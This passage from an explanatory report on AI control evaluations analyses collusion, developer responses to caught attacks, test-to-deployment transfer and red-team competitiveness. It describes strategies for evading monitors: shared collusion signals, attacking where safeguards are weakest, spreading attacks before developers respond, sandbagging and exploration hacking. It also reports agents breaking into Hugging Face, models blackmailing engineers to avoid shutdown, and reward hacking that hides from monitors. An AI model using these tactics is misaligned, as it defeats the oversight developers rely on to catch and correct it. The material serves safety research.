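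This is one reason to assume that coordination is perfect. Another is that copies unable to guess the same signal would need to exchange only one short message, such as a password, to coordinate. A channel open for a minute could be enough, and the agents in the July incident had a channel open for days.

But assuming perfect coordination can greatly understate safety. The table reuses the earlier example of a copy of the agent that flags 90% of attacks when it doesn't collude, with *h* at 0.25 and perfect auditors. It shows safety for a single attempt and, using the formula from Olmo's group, for an agent that keeps trying until an attack works or sets off an alarm.

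| Share of attacks in which the signal works | Safety, single attempt | Safety, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Half | 86.3% | 76.6% |
| All | 75% | 0% |

If the signal always works, the monitor never raises an alarm, so the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. If the signal fails half the time, the company will probably catch the agent before it succeeds. An evaluator who assumed no collusion would report 97.3% in both cases, while one who assumed perfect coordination would report zero.

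The agents' mistakes in July don't show which row is realistic. Running a joint project with hundreds of participants is much harder than recognising one agreed signal, and those agents weren't trying to deceive a monitor built on their own model. Evaluators who can't measure how reliable a signal would be can report the whole range, but only the last row is a bound.

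## What does it change if developers can train on the attacks they catch?

An agent that keeps attacking will usually set off an alarm eventually, and the developer can then respond. Control evaluations mostly leave this out. They keep the model and the safeguards, including the monitor and its threshold, fixed for the whole test, so catching an attack raises the detection count but doesn't change how the model or the safeguards behave afterward.

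Evaluators have to assume something about what the developer does after catching an attack. If they count how many of a fixed number of attacks get through, they assume the developer does nothing. The formula from Olmo's group stops at the first catch and counts the outcome as safe, which amounts to assuming that the developer's response works perfectly. Most real responses would fall between the two. Some could be worse than doing nothing, because training on caught attacks may teach an agent to hide later ones.

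### What a developer can do after a catch

A developer that has caught an attack has four main options:

- retrain the model, so that it attacks less;
- retrain the monitor, so that it flags similar attacks;
- change the rules or the agent's access, for instance by cutting its connection to the internet;
- stop the deployment.

In the formula R = h(1 − qs), a better monitor raises *q* and tighter access lowers *h*. Stopping the deployment ends the attempts. The effect of retraining the model is less clear. It might reduce the number of attempts, or leave the number unchanged and make each attempt harder to detect, which lowers *q* or *s*.

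Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes what a developer could do with one or a few examples of a model trying to escape. It uses "escape" to cover many kinds of harm that are hard to reverse. The simplest response is to stop using the model. The article recommends committing to this in advance, because many people will oppose a shutdown at the time, and customer contracts may penalise the company for downtime.

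If the developer won't stop, Redwood Research suggests using the caught attack to find others. Researchers can replay it with small changes to see what the model does, then train monitors on the results, perhaps pairing each attack with a harmless action that looks almost the same. They can also run the improved monitor over the agent's past work. This could reveal earlier attacks that failed unnoticed, or a backdoor that nobody has used yet, whose harm the company may still be able to prevent.

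The article's case for retraining the agent itself is much more tentative. Retraining might make the system more reliable, but the agent could learn from the examples which safeguards are in place and which approaches fail. The developer would also catch fewer attempts, and so have less to learn from. The retrained agent might also stop attacking in the exact situation where the developer caught it, even if it attacks just as often overall, so the original example would become less useful for testing.

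### Why evaluators leave the response out

One reason is that the first successful attack may be irreversible, in which case anything the developer learned from a later catch would come too late. Redwood Research advises safety researchers to focus on the period before a scheming model is first caught, and to make sure the model can't cause a catastrophe during it.

A fixed test is also simpler. Shlegeris's argument for simple rules, in the Redwood Research article on conservative assumptions, also applies fairly well to training. If a developer could take credit for what it expected to learn from attacks it had yet to catch, it would have a lot of freedom in choosing those expectations.

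Evaluators get 1,000 observations of the same system from 1,000 attacks only if the safeguards never change. If every catch changes the system, later attacks test a different system from the earlier ones, and the whole sequence is closer to a single observation.

A developer may have records of thousands of harmless actions but only one or two confirmed attacks to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this kind of imbalance on spam and honesty detection. When positive examples were very scarce, probes trained with many negative examples performed better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of each. This is mildly encouraging for developers who want to retrain a monitor, although detecting spam is very different from detecting a backdoor.

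Even with enough examples, nobody can be sure how far the effects of retraining will generalise. Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models. It had found that models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, but at first it did not know which changes to training would help beyond the scenarios it had caught. Anthropic was describing safety training, not control evaluations, but an evaluator who wanted to include retraining would also have to predict how far its effects would generalise.

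### Fifty attempts

Suppose an agent will make 50 attempts at some harm that the company can recover from. The safeguards catch each attempt with probability *d* = 20%. Caught attempts do no damage, and all the others succeed. If the company doesn't respond to its catches, 40 attempts succeed on average.

Now suppose the first catch teaches the company enough to detect every later attempt. The only successes are then the ones that come before the first catch. Let *E* be their expected number. With probability *d*, the safeguards catch the next attempt and the count ends. With probability 1 − *d*, the attempt succeeds and the company is back where it started, with *E* more successes to come. So

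> E = (1 − d)(1 + E)

and solving for *E* gives

> E = (1 − d)/d

At a detection rate of 20%, that is 0.8/0.2, or 4. (The derivation allows for unlimited attempts, but stopping at 50 makes almost no difference.)

The response could instead backfire. The first catch comes on the fifth attempt on average (1/*d*), which leaves 45. If retraining teaches the agent to conceal its attacks and the detection rate falls to 10%, 40.5 of those 45 succeed. Adding the four from before the catch makes 44.5. More generally, with *n* attempts and a detection rate of *d*′ after the first catch,

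> expected successes ≈ (1 − d)/d + (n − 1/d)(1 − d′)

as long as *n* is large enough for a catch to be almost certain. The table compares this company with one whose monitor starts out much better.

| Effect of the response | Detection starts at 20% | Detection starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 40 | 10 |
| Detection becomes perfect | 4 | 0.25 |
| Detection rate halves | 44.5 | 29.5 |
| Only one attempt, any response | 0.8 | 0.2 |

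With a poor monitor, the company has little to lose by retraining. If retraining could only make detection perfect or halve the detection rate, it would reduce the expected number of successful attacks as long as it had better than a one-in-nine chance of working. With the good monitor, it would need better than a two-in-three chance. So the better the safeguards were in the original test, the more careful a developer should be about a response that might teach concealment.

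In the last row, the agent makes a single decisive attempt. Nothing the company would do after catching the attempt can affect whether it succeeds, so training on caught attacks makes no difference.

If any one of many attempts could be decisive, however, how developers respond to each catch still matters. Redwood Research imagines safeguards that catch 99% of escape attempts, while the other 1% succeed. If the company carries on unchanged after each catch, the chance of at least one escape in 100 attempts is 63%. If it learns enough from each catch to halve the chance that the next attempt succeeds, the chance of an escape stays below 2% however many attempts the agent makes (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on).

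### Does training remove misbehaviour or hide it?

Most of the evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score during training without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the tests that grade its code. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the results of penalising a model when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises their finding as showing that the penalty can remove the visible evidence faster than the behaviour. *hacktrace* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, because training against a monitor changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect.

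Later researchers found similar problems with monitors that read only a model's output and with probes that read its internal activity. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, investigated why this happens in some cases and not others. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a monitor flagged an answer. The monitor was either a probe or a larger language model acting as a judge, and they ran each set-up ten times. With the simplest version of either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating.

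A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would do. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A real monitor keeps missing the same kinds of answer, so the model can learn the pattern, which it can't do when mistakes are random. The 50-attempt example has a similar weakness. Its 20% detection rate is an average over different kinds of attack, and an agent that learns which kinds get through can lower the rate without inventing new ones.

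The concealment also worked against monitors not used in training. In the runs that Wong and colleagues checked, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges. A developer that trains against one monitor and keeps another in reserve therefore can't assume that the second still works as well as it did before the training.

One of their experiments resembles retraining a monitor on caught attacks. The researchers trained a probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, none ended in cheating, and the model's internal activity showed no shift away from what the probe could detect. In seven new runs, which mostly differed in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the internal activity shifted about as much as it had with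 a general-purpose probe. So the model had begun to evade the probe, which a developer looking only at its behaviour would have missed.

Other designs worked better. When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift in internal activity, although some runs still cheated by exploiting mistakes the probe had made from the start. More capable judges lost less of their accuracy. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but were also more likely to teach evasion. Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. On medical questions, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion, the improved monitors reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On short biographies, where the model could gain by inventing facts, the best judge stopped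 the hacking but the best probe barely reduced it.

The developer also has to find out which result training has produced. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another fairly small model, against three monitors, with three runs for each that differed only in their random seed. For two of the monitors, the median suspicion score was zero at the end of every run, yet the share of answers that cheated ranged from 16% to 94% with one and from 9% to 93% with the other. The third monitor had passed its test before training, but during training it read the model's activity at a different point from the one where the researchers had validated it. Its score was close to zero throughout, and the model cheated on at least 95% of its answers.

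The six runs show that models with low scores after training can behave very differently. Zhou and Tao found out how much each model was cheating only by running its code on tests not used in training. Three runs per monitor are too few to show how often each result occurs, and Zhou and Tao used training settings in which earlier researchers had found evasion to be common.

Corrective training can leave a problem in place even when there is no monitor to evade. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% on the standard questions. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding task, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still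 misaligned. A company that retrained an agent and then tested it only on ordinary tasks could miss this kind of remaining misalignment.

### From reward hacking to caught attacks

If a developer trained on a few caught attacks and then stopped, this would put much less pressure on the model than these experiments did. Their models went through thousands of graded attempts and could be rewarded for any hack the monitor missed. But if the developer kept rewarding the agent for finished work, it would also reinforce the attacks nobody had caught, and the pressure would be much the same.

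The models in these experiments were also learning shortcuts, not pursuing hidden goals. A scheming model that could work out why an attack had failed might need only one example to avoid the mistake. So although the experiments show that concealment is possible and depends on how the developer trains, they don't supply a value for *d*′.

Detection can get worse without the model learning anything about the monitor. Shlegeris points out in the Redwood Research article that training against scheming makes incompetent schemers less likely and competent ones more likely. Something similar could happen to a single agent's attacks. Suppose half of its attacks are clumsy and half are careful, and the safeguards catch 30% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones, or 20% overall. If retraining eliminates the clumsy attacks, the detection rate falls to 10%, but harm can rise or fall depending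 on whether careful attacks replace them. If the agent still makes all 45 remaining attempts, now carefully, the total is again 44.5 successes, compared with 40 without training. If the clumsy attacks simply stop, about 22 careful ones remain and the total falls to about 24.

The company also can't tell from the number of alarms alone whether training has reduced the number of attempts or made them harder to detect. Without training, it would expect to catch nine of the last 45 attempts. If training cuts the detection rate from 20% to 10%, the company catches 4.5 on average and 40.5 succeed. If training instead halves the number of attempts and leaves the detection rate at 20%, the company still catches 4.5 on average, but 18 succeed.

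### OpenAI's response in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced changes that included something of all four responses:

- **Stopping work.** Right after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some outputs over others, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it made the announcement.
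- **Changing access.** It required stronger isolation for software written by its models, and it separated riskier work from the internet so that breaking one layer would not be enough to get out.
- **Changing the monitor.** It had previously monitored only some of the training and research runs in which models used tools. It extended monitoring to all such training and evaluation for models at or above the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.
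- **Changing the training.** It began to apply its alignment methods at more stages, including better detection and discouragement of unsafe behaviour and of attempts to exploit weaknesses in oversight.

OpenAI had another reason to act besides the incident. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved in the attack, and that OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development at that threshold. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It might have done less if the break-in had been its only reason.

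Most of these changes don't depend on generalising from the caught attack. Isolation, if it works, also works against attacks nobody has seen before, and adding a monitor to runs that had none raises *q* from zero. Concealment could become a problem with the changes to training, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it has trained any model on records of the July attack. It also gives no detection rates from before or after the changes. Because it made them all at about the same time, even a clear improvement would not show which one had worked. The case mainly shows that real developers change several things at once and don't necessarily stop all work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI was pausing only some of its work.

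### How long a response takes

In the 50-attempt example, the company responds before the agent can try again. In practice, someone has to notice the alarm, work out what happened and decide what to do. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. These steps can take about an hour, and retraining a monitor or investigating an incident properly would take far longer.

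If the agent makes *L* more attempts during the delay, the safeguards still miss each of them with probability 1 − *d*. Even a perfect response then leaves

> expected successes ≈ (1 − d)/d + L(1 − d)

provided that the agent has at least *L* attempts left. With a detection rate of 20% and ten attempts during the delay, the total rises from 4 to 12. If the agent tries once a day, an hour's delay costs almost nothing. If it tries once a minute, it makes all its remaining attempts before anyone pauses it, and 40 succeed, exactly as if there had been no response.

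A scheming model that expected developers to respond to the attacks they caught would have a reason to attack in many places at once. Redwood researchers who considered a hypothetical deployment of 200 million tasks suggest pausing every untrusted model if the monitor's alarms suddenly spike. Developers could do this before they understood the attack, but only if the monitor detected at least some of the attempts.

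A developer can also recognise a problem but respond too weakly, as OpenAI did in July when it erased its agents' messages and the agents were soon communicating again. An evaluator who had assumed that discovering the messages ended the threat would have overstated safety.

### Putting the response into the test

Counting attacks against fixed safeguards understates safety if the developer can recover from each successful attack, the attempts are spread over time and the response works. In the example, evaluators would report 40 successes when the true number was 4. The same count overstates safety if the deployment continues and the response teaches the model to conceal its attacks. A score that stops at the first catch is less robust, because it overstates safety whenever the developer continues the deployment with an imperfect response.

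To test a realistic response, evaluators would have to specify what evidence counts as a catch, how long the developer takes to act on it, and how many attempts the agent can make in the meantime. They would also have to decide in advance what the developer changes and which examples it trains on. Those examples should include the auditors' mistakes. If sabotage was rare and the auditors made errors at the same rates as those in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, a developer that trained on everything they flagged would train mostly on honest work.

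If the developer retrains the red-team model and it stops attacking, the new training may only have undone the red team's training. Evaluators should therefore let the red team study the changed safeguards, train its model again and continue. They also need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the monitor, like the separate tests that Zhou and Tao used.

Finally, they would have to repeat the whole sequence many times, because the same training can turn out very differently from one run to the next. Showing that fewer than 5% of runs end badly would take 59 runs without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for planted test cases. Each run would need its own attacks, catches and retraining.

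An option that takes less work is to keep the test fixed and use it only for the period before the first catch, where (1 − *d*)/*d* gives the expected number of successes. After any significant response to a catch, the developer would treat the system as new and evaluate it again before continuing. Redwood Research expects that safety arguments will have to rely partly on other evidence as catches accumulate, because methods that learn from real attacks may not improve the score in a control evaluation. Either way, the developer would have to keep the agent switched off or closely restricted until the new evaluation was finished.

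## Do results from a test environment carry over to real deployment?

A developer that re-evaluates its agent after each caught attack will usually do so in a test environment. The result is a good guide to deployment only if the agent has similar tasks, tools and access in both settings, and therefore similar opportunities for harm. Kaur calls this distributional validity. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes how hard it is to learn much about any other setting from test results.

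A mismatch can change every quantity in the formula R = h(1 − qs). An agent with access to more services has more ways to do damage, which raises *h*. A monitor may find attacks harder to spot in unfamiliar work, which lowers *q*. Auditors who could follow a small test program may be unable to follow the company's real one, which lowers *s*.

The alarm threshold may not transfer either. Suppose evaluators set it at a suspicion score of 6 because only 5% of honest runs in the test score higher. If the agent's real job involves a lot of passwords and deleted files, perhaps 20% of its honest runs will score above 6. The company then has to audit four times as many honest runs as it planned, or raise the threshold and catch fewer attacks.

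Copying the company's own system for the test only partly solves the problem. In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk about work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Soto points out that evaluators still have to make up the inputs somehow, and these will probably differ from the inputs in deployment.

### When the agent can choose where to attack

Even a test with exactly the right mix of tasks can mislead if evaluators report only the average. Suppose the coding agent does 90% of its work on the company's website and 10% on its payment system, and auditors recognise every attack they read. On the website, a quarter of attacks would succeed if nobody checked them, and the monitor sends 90% of attacks to an auditor. On the payment system, half would succeed, and the monitor sends only 45% because ordinary payment work also looks suspicious. An attack therefore has a 2.5% chance of succeeding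 on the website and a 27.5% chance on the payment system, but the weighted average is 5%.

Evaluators who sampled tasks at random would therefore report 95% safety. The table shows what happens if the agent doesn't attack at random. The last column uses the formula from Olmo's group for an agent that keeps trying.

| Share of attacks on the payment system | Safety, single attempt | Safety, repeated attempts |
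|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| 10%, the same as its share of tasks | 95% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 81.8% |
| All | 72.5% | 62.1% |

The agent needs no memory and no contact with other copies to do this. Each instance can behave well on website tasks and attack when it gets a payment task. Over 50 tasks, the chance of getting at least one payment task is above 99%. The agent must, however, know or correctly guess where the safeguards are weak. If it wrongly chose to attack on the website tasks instead, the average would slightly understate safety.

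If safety in a different test environment were 95% on every task, evaluators would predict the company's average correctly but have no warning about the payment system. Olmo and colleagues make the same general point and cite a 2026 paper by Ge-Wang and others, which found that letting attackers choose their opportunities meaningfully decreases safety.

Evaluators can report safety separately for each environment, or let the red team decide where to attack. Both need more data than a single average does. The 1,000 LinuxArena attacks come to about 100 per environment but only about 11 for each of the 92 harmful side tasks, too few to measure safety precisely on any one task.

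### Predicting one environment from another

Olmo and colleagues ran their LinuxArena attacks to test how well control evaluations transfer. They treated LinuxArena as the deployment and tried to predict its results in two ways.

The first was to use results from BashArena, another purpose-built test environment, as predictions for LinuxArena. The researchers ran 1,000 attacks in BashArena with the same attacker and monitors.

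The second method, called a simulated control evaluation, uses the deployment's own tasks but never carries out the attacks. The attacker issues commands as usual, and a language model, GPT-6 Astra, simulates the computer's responses. This simulator has a record of an honest run on the same task and can read the environment's code. Since a scoring program can't check an attack that never happened, another model estimates the probability that the attack would have worked.

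Predictions based on BashArena differed from the safety measured in LinuxArena by 10.1 percentage points, and predictions based on simulation differed by 3.6. Both figures are root mean squared errors across five monitors at a 5% audit budget. Overestimates and underestimates therefore don't cancel out, and the figures don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

BashArena was a poor guide partly because its attacks looked different to the monitors. Predictions of the average suspicion score were off by 2.8 points on the 10-point scale when based on BashArena, and by 0.26 when based on simulation. Fewer than 50 simulated tasks also predicted safety better than the 1,000 attacks in BashArena.

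### Equal averages, different tasks

On average, 25.5% of the real attacks in LinuxArena succeeded, and the judging model estimated 25.4% for the simulated ones. This close match may be the result of two errors that offset each other. When the researchers tested the judge on real attacks, it overestimated their success rate by 3.7 points. If it overestimated the simulated attacks by the same amount, only about 21.7% of those would really have succeeded, which would suggest that the simulator made attacks slightly too hard. Olmo and colleagues caution that they can't separate the two errors precisely.

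The agreement was also much weaker for individual tasks. After allowing for chance variation between runs, the simulation's systematic error was 19.2 percentage points. Predicting the overall average for every task would typically be off by 35.5 points, the standard deviation of true success rates across tasks. The simulation's error is well below that, but when it predicts 40% for a particular task, the true rate could easily be 20% or 60%.

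With an average of 25.5%, the spread could be at most about 44 points, which would occur if every task either always or never allowed a successful attack. The actual spread is 35.5 points. Comparing the squares of these two spreads suggests that about two-thirds of the variation in outcomes comes from the task and a third from luck. An agent that could recognise the favourable tasks would gain a lot by waiting for one.

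Simulation is better at finding the broad areas where safeguards are weak. Safety varied between categories of side task with a standard deviation of 20.2 points, while the simulation's systematic error for a category was only 4.6 points. The simulation was less accurate on differences between the ten environments, accounting for 78% of the variance in safety, compared with 95% for the categories. Five of the 92 side tasks produced about half of the total squared error for success rates.

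Evaluators should be careful about using such predictions to identify the most dangerous task. The task with the highest predicted success rate is likely to be one whose rate the simulation overestimated, and the task that is actually most dangerous may be one whose rate it underestimated.

### What the study leaves open

LinuxArena is also a test environment, so the study measures transfer between two test environments, not from a test to a company's real systems. Olmo and colleagues also simulated ordinary agent sessions from work at Redwood Research. When they asked a model to pick out the real continuation of a session, it chose the simulated one 41% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But these sessions contained no attacks, so this result shows only that the simulator can imitate honest work.

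A simulation can look realistic without being accurate. In one experiment, when the simulator criticised and revised its own responses, the results became harder to distinguish from real ones, but predictions of attack success and safety got worse.

The method assumes that the simulator is trustworthy. If it colluded with the attacker, it could hide successful attacks and make safety look higher than it is. This is a significant assumption because the simulator, GPT-6 Astra, is a newer model than the attacker. Olmo and colleagues don't yet know how to get reliable results from an untrusted simulator.

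The researchers also had not tuned the safeguards or attacks against the simulator over many rounds, as red and blue teams normally would. With repeated tuning, a red team might settle on attacks that work only in simulation, which would understate safety, or a blue team might build a monitor that relies on the simulator's mistakes, which would overstate it. The researchers did try one round, in which they gave a small monitor descriptions of simulated attacks to look for. The monitor then caught more of the real attacks on tasks it had not seen, and did almost as well as when the descriptions came from real attacks in the same environment. It is unknown whether the benefit would last over repeated rounds.

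### Real responses or the right tasks

Evaluators who can't attack the live system have to give up some realism. A purpose-built environment actually executes every command, but its tasks aren't the ones the agent does in deployment. A simulation uses those tasks, but its responses are made up. A working replica of the deployment would avoid both problems, but Olmo's group note that building one can be expensive or impossible when an agent depends on many services whose contents keep changing.

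Evaluators can also test a developer's own safeguards in place. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* reports that one Redwood employee and one METR employee spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. But tests closer to real systems can do more damage. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. Testing without internet access is safer, but it leaves out access that a deployed agent may have.

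In the LinuxArena study, the wrong tasks did more harm than invented responses. OpenAI found the opposite when it forecast how often its models would misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from an existing model's deployment and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies, then compared the count with real use after the new model's release.

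The typical forecast was fairly close, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast rate for one kind of misbehaviour was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. If it had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors from the environment and from the mix of conversations sometimes partly cancelled each other out.

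The two studies are compatible. OpenAI took its conversations from the same product only months earlier, so the tasks had barely changed, whereas BashArena and LinuxArena gave the agent quite different work. A developer with recent records of its agent's work may do best to use them for simulation. If the agent is about to start a new kind of job, the developer has no suitable records, and faithful execution in a purpose-built environment may be its best option.

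OpenAI could also check its forecasts after release, because ordinary misbehaviour shows up in ordinary use. A control evaluator can't check predictions about attacks until a real model attacks and somebody notices. A developer can check predictions about what happens when the model isn't attacking, such as whether the monitor flags the planned 5% of real work.

Any test based on a sample can miss rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Control evaluations partly avoid this problem because the red-team model attacks every time, but they can still miss rare opportunities to attack. In Redwood's hypothetical deployment of 200 million tasks, an opportunity that arose once in 10 million tasks would occur about 20 times. A sample of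 1,000 tasks would almost certainly not include it, but an agent that chose when to attack might wait for it.

Past records also can't include opportunities created by tools the agent doesn't have yet. In 2025, *Why it's hard to make settings for high stakes control* argued that real deployments were a poor basis for control research because companies gave agents little autonomy and little access to dangerous resources. Companies have since given agents much more of both, so the objection is weaker now, but it applies again whenever a developer expands what an agent may do.

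### How much strength to give the red team

A test can also differ from deployment in what it allows the attacker to do. Soto gives the example of a model that lacks some ability, according to tests that account for deliberate underperformance. A red team could fine-tune the model to give it that ability. Soto thinks evaluators should probably forbid this, because it would make the red team stronger than the real model and the evaluation "too conservative". But if the tests were wrong and the model already had the ability, an evaluation that forbade the fine-tuning would overstate safety.

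Evaluators have to make many such decisions. Soto suggests leaving them to an impartial "green team" advised by outside experts. This team would play much the same role as the judge in the procedure from Balesni's group. It can settle how strong the attacker is, but not whether the attacker would attack the way a real scheming model would.

### Which way the error points

When evaluators apply a result to a different environment, they usually can't tell in advance whether it will be too high or too low. Research outside control has found errors in both directions:

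- Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, tested agents that control lights in a smart home. A simulator passed all 240 trials, but a camera caught 42 failures that lasted less than a second. A second simulator had the same blind spots as the first.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models dealt with warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so here the tests understated safety.
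- *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and others in which language models stood in for customers. Agents' results were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones.

Hsu and Arnesen link the gap they report to what models believed a test was for, which matters less in a control evaluation. But control evaluations can overstate or understate safety for other reasons. Olmo's group chose LinuxArena tasks in which the legitimate work overlapped with the harmful side task, which probably makes attacks easier to hide than on a typical task. Results on these tasks would understate safety against an agent that attacked at random. An agent that chose when to attack would look for such overlap, so for that agent the same results might estimate safety accurately or even overstate it.

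When measured safety is high, however, true safety can be much further below the measurement than above it. If evaluators measure 95% safety, true safety can be at most five points higher, but a downward error of 10 points, about the size of BashArena's, would mean 85% safety and three times the measured risk. Developers are most likely to deploy an agent after a high score, when a large transfer error can only mean that the agent is less safe than they think.

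## Does a model built to misbehave predict how a real scheming model would act?

Even if a test environment matched deployment exactly, the attacker in it would still be a stand-in, and evaluators have no known scheming model to compare it with.

Measured safety is a valid lower bound on actual safety if the red team's attacks work at least as well as a real scheming model's would, even if the two sets of attacks look completely different. Control researchers call this condition red-team competitiveness. Resemblance matters more when developers use the red team's attacks for something else, such as training a monitor, because the monitor may learn to spot features that a real schemer's attacks wouldn't have.

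### Planning an attack and carrying it out

People can plan the attack, for instance by deciding which part of the company's software to target, but the model has to write a working backdoor.

A red team can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose a simple plan gets an attack past the monitor 20% of the time and a cleverer plan 60%. The model's backdoors would work 25% of the time if it tried its hardest and 10% if it held back. If auditors recognise every attack they read, the evaluators would report these figures for a single attempt:

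| | Model tries its hardest | Model holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Red team thinks only of the simple plan | 95% | 98% |
| Red team finds the cleverer plan | 85% | 94% |

If a real scheming model would use the cleverer plan and try its hardest, true safety is 85% and the other three figures are too high. If it would think only of the simple plan, true safety is 95%, and a red team that used the cleverer plan would understate safety by ten percentage points.

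As explained earlier, training can improve a model's backdoors more easily than its strategy. A scheming model asked for its best plan can also offer a worse one, which is another reason to get the plans from people.

### Why a model might hold back

A scheming model has a reason to attack badly in a test. If its backdoors fail, the developer may decide that light safeguards are enough, and the model can attack properly once it is working under them.

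*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half of the test questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. The experiment shows that models can sandbag, but because the researchers supplied both the goal and the incentive, it does not show how often models would do so unprompted.

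If a model is able to scheme, a developer can't easily argue that it is unable to sandbag. Monitoring the model's reasoning might reveal an intention to sandbag, but in 2024 Balesni and colleagues considered this impossible for a model that can scheme without writing anything down. The remaining option is to train the model so that it stops sandbagging.

### Exposing a hidden ability by fine-tuning

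The researchers collect examples of very good performance, fine-tune the model on some of them, and test it on other tasks from the same pool. If the model performs well on the training tasks, feigning inability on the test tasks should be very hard, because nothing distinguishes the two sets.

This method works most cleanly when each task needs one short answer. A coding agent takes many steps, and after the first few it is responding to its own earlier work, which the training examples didn't contain. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether an advanced model could notice the difference and start holding back again. The method also assumes that the model can't interfere with its own training, an ability they thought might be far beyond the systems of the time.

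Fine-tuning can miss a real ability if the examples are poor. They may be written by people who are worse than the model at hiding backdoors, or generated by a model that was itself sandbagging. Even excellent examples may show a method other than the one the model is best at. Balesni et al. imagine a model that can solve hard physics problems either by exact mathematics or by writing a simulation. If all the examples use mathematics, the fine-tuned model will seldom try a simulation, and the test will underestimate its ability if simulation was its real strength.

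Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in principle because it rewards any method that works. But a model can keep its best method out of the training by never trying it, which researchers call exploration hacking. The usual countermeasure is to add demonstrations of many different methods to the training. If each of 10,000 demonstrations had a 0.01% chance of using the hidden method, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did, and training could then reinforce it. Demonstrations don't help if the hidden method is one that no human demonstrator would think of.

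Fine-tuning can also teach the model something it couldn't do before. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and others, who trained a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. A model might learn to carry out such a plan without being able to come up with it. Balesni and colleagues don't count such models, called "sleeper agents," as schemers, though the models may be useful for studying scheming.

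*h* is too low, and the evaluation overstates safety, if training fails to bring out an ability the model already has, while *h* is too high, and the evaluation understates safety, if training teaches the model a new ability. The amount of training needed is a rough guide to whether the ability is new. If a few examples sharply improve the model's backdoors, it could probably write them already, but if the improvement takes many thousands, the training may have taught it how.

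Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing a series of models at regular intervals of capability. If each model attacks better than the last until the newest suddenly does worse, the newest may be underperforming on purpose. To avoid detection, it would have to guess what score its evaluators expect. For the comparison to work, the models must differ only in size or in the computing power used to train or run them, and their abilities must grow smoothly enough to predict.

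Researchers could check the whole procedure by having one team train a model to hide an ability and a second team try to recover it. If the second team fails, the procedure is inadequate. Success is weaker evidence, because a model trained to hide an ability may not hide it the way a real schemer would.

### Can people out-attack the model?

The case that a red team can match a scheming model rests partly on the disadvantages already described. A model whose private planning is limited has less time to think, less information about the safeguards and little chance to practise. The red team also only has to match what the model could manage unaided on a real attempt, usually while appearing to do its assigned work. It doesn't need to extract everything the model could ever do with the best future techniques.

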